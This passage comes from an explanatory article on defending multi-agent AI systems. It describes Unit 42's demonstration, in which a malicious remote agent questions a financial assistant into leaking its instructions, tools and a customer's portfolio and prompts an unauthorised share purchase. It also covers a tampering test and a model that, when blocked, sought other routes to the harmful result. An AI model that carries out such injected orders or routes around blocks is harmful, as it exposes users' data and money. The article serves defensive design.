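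Requiring approval for purchases does not prevent the disclosure, because the financial assistant gives away the data by answering questions. A developer could require approval for every message to a remote agent, but in Unit 42's demonstration the customer would have faced about eight approval prompts, each for a question that seemed reasonable.

Unit 42 also recommends showing users what their agent is doing, with live logs, visible tool calls and a mark on instructions from remote agents. A customer who saw the assistant sending out its list of tools might stop the conversation. But the display doesn't pause the agent, so the customer has to be watching at the right moment. Nobody can take back data that the research assistant has already received. Unit 42 expects the display to make users more likely to catch an attack, but did not test this.

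### Permissions for one agent and one job

In the ADK repository, Google's sorting agent could start a stronger agent because it posted from an account with collaborator status. If it had used its own account without that status, the same manipulated comment would not have started the stronger agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out more generally that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what anyone has authorised it to do there.

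*AgentCap* (2026) binds each permission to one agent and one session, so agents do not gain each other's permissions by exchanging messages. When an agent requests an action, a policy engine decides whether to allow it and, if so, issues a narrow permission. A gateway checks that permission before forwarding the call to an MCP server. An agent can pass part of its authority to another, but the recipient cannot exceed the original limits on actions, resources, time and budget.

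Under this design, an order from the research assistant gives the financial assistant no new right to buy shares, but the financial assistant may already have that right because trading is part of its job. AGNTCY distinguishes *standing authority*, which an agent has all the time, from *task-bound authority*, which covers one job and expires with it. Its software can already enforce standing authority through lists of permitted tools. If buy_stock is on the financial assistant's list, the malicious purchase passes the check. Task-bound authority for a news request would exclude buy_stock, but AGNTCY is still specifying the format for this kind of authority.

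An A2A message does not name the operation it requests. The receiving agent has to work that out from ordinary text, so a policy has no fixed operation name to check. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation in advance. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing rights, so that a malicious caller could not use it to gain new ones.

### The Rule of Two

A developer can also avoid giving an agent a dangerous combination of abilities. Meta's rule is that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any session:

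- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to read untrusted input, access private data, and take actions or communicate externally should either start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, such as human approval. Unit 42's financial assistant had all three abilities, since it read the research assistant's replies, held the customer's portfolio, and could both trade and send messages. Removing buy_stock would not have been enough, because the assistant could still communicate externally by sending messages to the research assistant.

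The financial assistant could instead request the news in a separate session that has no access to the portfolio or the brokerage account. The research assistant could then keep asking questions without learning what the customer owned, although it might still extract the system instructions and the list of tools. Meta also allows an agent to browse the internet first, then turn off external communication before opening private data. In Unit 42's demonstration, the customer had asked for the portfolio first, so the software would have needed a new session for the news.

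In a separate session, the research assistant cannot tailor the briefing to the customer's holdings. The software should also show the briefing directly to the customer, because copying it into the session that handles the account would also copy any instruction it contains. The briefing could still be false, which Meta acknowledges is a lesser harm that its rule does not prevent.

### Carrying the user's identity through a chain

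Permission checks get harder when work passes through several agents. In A2A, each agent authenticates only to the next one. If the financial assistant gives a task to the research assistant, which passes part of it to a data provider, the data provider can verify that the research assistant is calling but not that the customer started the job.

This gap leads to the misleading credential requests that Lotfi and colleagues identified. If the customer supplies the credentials, an agent in the middle can keep a copy and reuse it. To prevent this, Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that names the original user and the chain of agents. Credentials would also work only at their intended destination and only for the holder of a particular cryptographic key, so a copy would be useless to the agent in the middle. Their formal model of the protocol satisfied the security rule only with the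 token.

AGNTCY gives an example of what such a token could contain. An engineer has asked agents to repair a slow checkout system, and one of them needs to restart a payment service:

| Part of the token | Content in the example | What it allows a recipient to check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the engineer | whose authority the agents are using |
| Actors | two agents, one nested inside the other | which agents the authority passed through |
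| Key | the fingerprint of a cryptographic key | whether the sender is the rightful holder |
| Task | the taskId and contextId | which job the permission belongs to |
| Details | restart, for one named service | whether the action is within the permission |
| Expiry | a fixed time | whether the permission is still valid |

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested a related design on a simulated insurance claim. The claim passed from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. The researchers tried 15 kinds of tampering, including impersonation, replayed messages and altered amounts, and the checks rejected 14. They missed one, which added the power to approve the reimbursement when the patient's agent delegated to the hospital's agent. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right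 order, but not whether their powers had grown.

A separate test exposed a more serious weakness, which was that all the agents that created or checked the record of authority shared one secret key. The hospital's agent could therefore raise the permitted amount from €120 to €9,000 and produce a valid record, which the insurer's agent accepted. If the originator signed the permission with its own private key, the hospital's agent could not change it unnoticed. The full set of checks was fast, taking a median of 5.1 milliseconds on one computer, excluding network time.

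*AIP* (2026) counted four Internet Engineering Task Force drafts from early 2026 that address parts of the identity problem. It found no working protocol that combined the delegation features it considered necessary across both MCP and A2A.

Even a perfect token proves only that an agent has permission. If the customer's token covers only market news, the broker can reject the purchase. If it covers trading in general, the broker will accept an order that the research assistant prompted, because the financial assistant is acting with the customer's authority. The disclosure needs no token, since the financial assistant is just sending text to an agent it is allowed to contact.

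### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to prevent the remote agent's words from influencing the choice of action at all. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on Simon Willison's *dual-LLM pattern*. Garby and colleagues (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe this pattern as a division of work between two models. A privileged model plans and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly, while a quarantined model reads the data but can only return values. CaMeL adds code generation and labels that record where data came from. Applied to the customer's news request, the combination would work roughly as follows:

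1. The privileged model reads the customer's request and writes a short program. The program asks the research assistant for news, has the quarantined model summarise the reply, and shows the summary to the customer.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the reply with a label showing that it came from the research assistant, and the privileged model does not see it.
3. The quarantined model reads the reply. If the reply contains an order to buy shares, the quarantined model has no tool for carrying it out. The worst it can do is return a bad summary.
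4. The summary keeps the label. If a later step tried to use it in a sensitive call, the software would check the label and could refuse.

The labels matter because an attack can succeed without changing the plan. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a transfer in which the agent follows the user's intended steps but takes the destination account number from text the attacker controls. This attack needs no malicious instruction. A fixed plan would let the transfer through, but a label on the account number would show that it came from an untrusted source.

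According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL and a similar system called FIDES both report strong results on AgentDojo. Such defenses usually make agents less useful. *Twin Agent* (2026) found that earlier designs with separate privileges greatly reduced successful attacks but often completed far fewer tasks because they tightly restricted the flow of information. Its own design passes a compressed context between the separated agents. The paper reports an attack success rate of almost 0% and slightly better task performance than the unprotected agent, possibly because a shorter context is easier for a model to use.

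Somebody also has to decide what an agent may release. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that such a policy has to be written for each task and doesn't isolate the harm an injection adds. The paper instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. Only leaks that the imaginary agent would not have caused count against the defence. If the customer's plan involves telling the research assistant which industries to cover, that disclosure is not a failure, but sending the whole portfolio would be, unless the plan allowed that too.

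### Plans that have to change

A plan fixed in advance works badly when a remote agent has a legitimate question. If the research assistant needs to know which industries to cover and the program has no step for answering the question, the job fails. Letting the privileged model read the question would solve this, but would also expose the model to the attacker's text.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise for systems in which a coordinator directs several agents. An agent that cannot finish its step chooses a reason from a fixed list, such as "directive underspecified" or "information not found". The planner receives the reason but none of the agent's own words. It can then repair the plan with seven operations, including rewording an instruction, adding a step and giving the work to another agent. Software rejects the new plan if it uses an ability the user has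 not authorised, or sends one agent's output to another that is not allowed to receive it.

With this design, the research assistant could report that its instructions were ambiguous, but it could not ask for the portfolio. The planner might try to help by supplying an earlier result, but a policy could forbid it from supplying the portfolio.

Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks that required a change of plan, with 14 attack goals and one malicious agent on the team. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks. ControlValve, an earlier defence that sets the permitted interactions before work starts, blocked 69.8%, and the undefended Magentic-One blocked 35.0%. With no malicious agent, Kaer completed 64.3% of tasks and ControlValve 54.3%. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the security gap was smaller, with Kaer blocking 88.0% of attacks and ControlValve 80.4%, but Kaer completed nearly twice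 as many tasks as ControlValve. These results are good, but the same researchers designed the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the agents' ordinary results, which Kaer passes to later agents unchecked. When Mallick and colleagues added a language model to check each result, the share of blocked attacks rose from about 87% to 96.8% with both models. But this checker reads text from the malicious agent, so an attacker might learn to get past it, as adaptive attackers did with filters.

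Kaer also assumes that one operator controls the coordinator and makes every agent use tools through the same gateway. A bank could impose this on its own agents but not on another company's research assistant. The bank could still convert that assistant's failure messages into entries from a fixed list before passing them to its own planner.

### Labels that follow data between agents

Other designs from 2026 let agents exchange free text but track its origin. *SafeFlow* (2026) labels protected sources, such as private records and login details, and risky destinations, such as external messages and destructive changes. The labels follow the data from agent to agent. When protected data is about to reach a forbidden destination, SafeFlow blocks the action unless the task requires it and the recipient is authorised.

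This addresses the disclosure. The portfolio would be labeled as sensitive data, and a message to the research assistant would count as external. The check doesn't depend on how innocent the research assistant's question sounds.

Labels work only on channels that the software monitors. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), one agent passed an untrusted instruction to a second, and the software blocked the second agent's critical call because the label had stayed with the message. The defence did not cover the case where the first agent paraphrased the instruction over an unmonitored channel. The financial assistant's owner can therefore last check a message reliably just before it is sent to the other company.

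*Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a system that tries to recover some of the work that such blocking would lose. When its policy rejects an action, the system generates another instead of abandoning the task. No attack succeeded in 2,240 AgentDojo runs, and the system completed the user's task in 1,640 of them (73%). Without an attack, it completed 88 of 120 tasks securely, compared with only 9 for the undefended agent. The undefended agent's score is so low that the test setup may have handicapped it, so the comparison is a poor measure of how much the defence reduces usefulness.

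### Which layer stopped the attack?

An overall success rate does not reveal whether a model refused an attack or other software blocked it. Yuelin Han separated the two in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, a paper from October 2026. A logged-in agent sent tasks over A2A that tried to make the receiving agent run a harmful program. Han combined three agent programs with five Chinese commercial models and recorded the traffic between each program and its model. With three versions of the attack and 20 repetitions of each, there were 900 runs:

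| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not carry out the harmful part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model started, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent's software blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The model complied fully in 325 runs, and the software stopped only about a quarter of those. When the software blocked one route, the model often tried another way to get the same result. A rule that restricts only one tool therefore gives little protection if the agent has other tools that can do similar things.

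With the same five models, attacks succeeded in 12% of runs when the agent program was Hermes, 24% when it was OpenClaw and 45% when it was Claude Code. Hermes adds a warning to A2A messages telling the model to treat them as untrusted. In 20 runs with one model, replacing the warning with neutral wording raised the success rate from 0% to 60%. Similar warnings reduced the success rate from 95% to 0% for a malicious tool and from 35% to 0% for a contaminated memory.

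Developers will probably see smaller effects than these, because Han chose the combination of program, model and attack in which Hermes differed most from the others, and the attacks followed fixed procedures. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search defeated similar markers almost every time. The warnings are worth including because they add very little overhead, but they still depend on the model responding correctly.

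Han tuned the attacks to produce a range of outcomes, so the 27% is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. None of the agents limited what a logged-in partner could ask for, so the study did not measure the effect of permission limits. Han's victim agent also received the work, whereas Unit 42's had delegated it.

### Both of Unit 42's cases, control by control

Nobody seems to have run these controls against Unit 42's two agents. The table is therefore an inference from how each control works, assuming that it works as intended:

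| Control | Disclosure | Share purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | stops nothing, as the research assistant is genuine | stops nothing, for the same reason |
| Context grounding | may end the session at a late question, after some data has gone | probably ends the session when the order arrives |
| Approval of purchases | stops nothing | stops the call if the customer refuses |
| Display of agent activity | may prompt the customer to interrupt the questions | probably reveals the purchase only afterwards |
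| Permissions for the news task only | stops nothing already in the context from leaving | stops the call to buy_stock |
| Separate session for news | keeps the portfolio out of the context, but not the instructions or tool list | leaves no brokerage account for the call to use |
| Delegation token | stops nothing | lets the broker reject the order if the token covers only news |
| Plan fixed in advance | leaves no step for answering the questions | leaves no step for buying shares |
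| Labels on data | stop the message that contains private data | stop the call if the research assistant's text influenced it |

Out-of-band approval is the simplest protection against the purchase because it leaves the rest of the assistant unchanged and interrupts the customer only for trades. Protecting against the disclosure requires limiting what the financial assistant's model can read or send. Of the controls in the table, only the separate session, the fixed plan and the labels reliably keep the portfolio from reaching the research assistant.

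Labels are harder to apply than the table suggests. Once the model has read the portfolio, anything it writes might contain part of it, so a cautious system would have to label all its later messages as sensitive. In Unit 42's demonstration, the portfolio was already in the context, so such a system would have blocked the harmless request for a market briefing along with the leak. Starting a new session for the news avoids this, and so does keeping the portfolio out of the model's context until a step needs it. The research assistant's legitimate question about industries would still need an answer, and the customer is the safest source.
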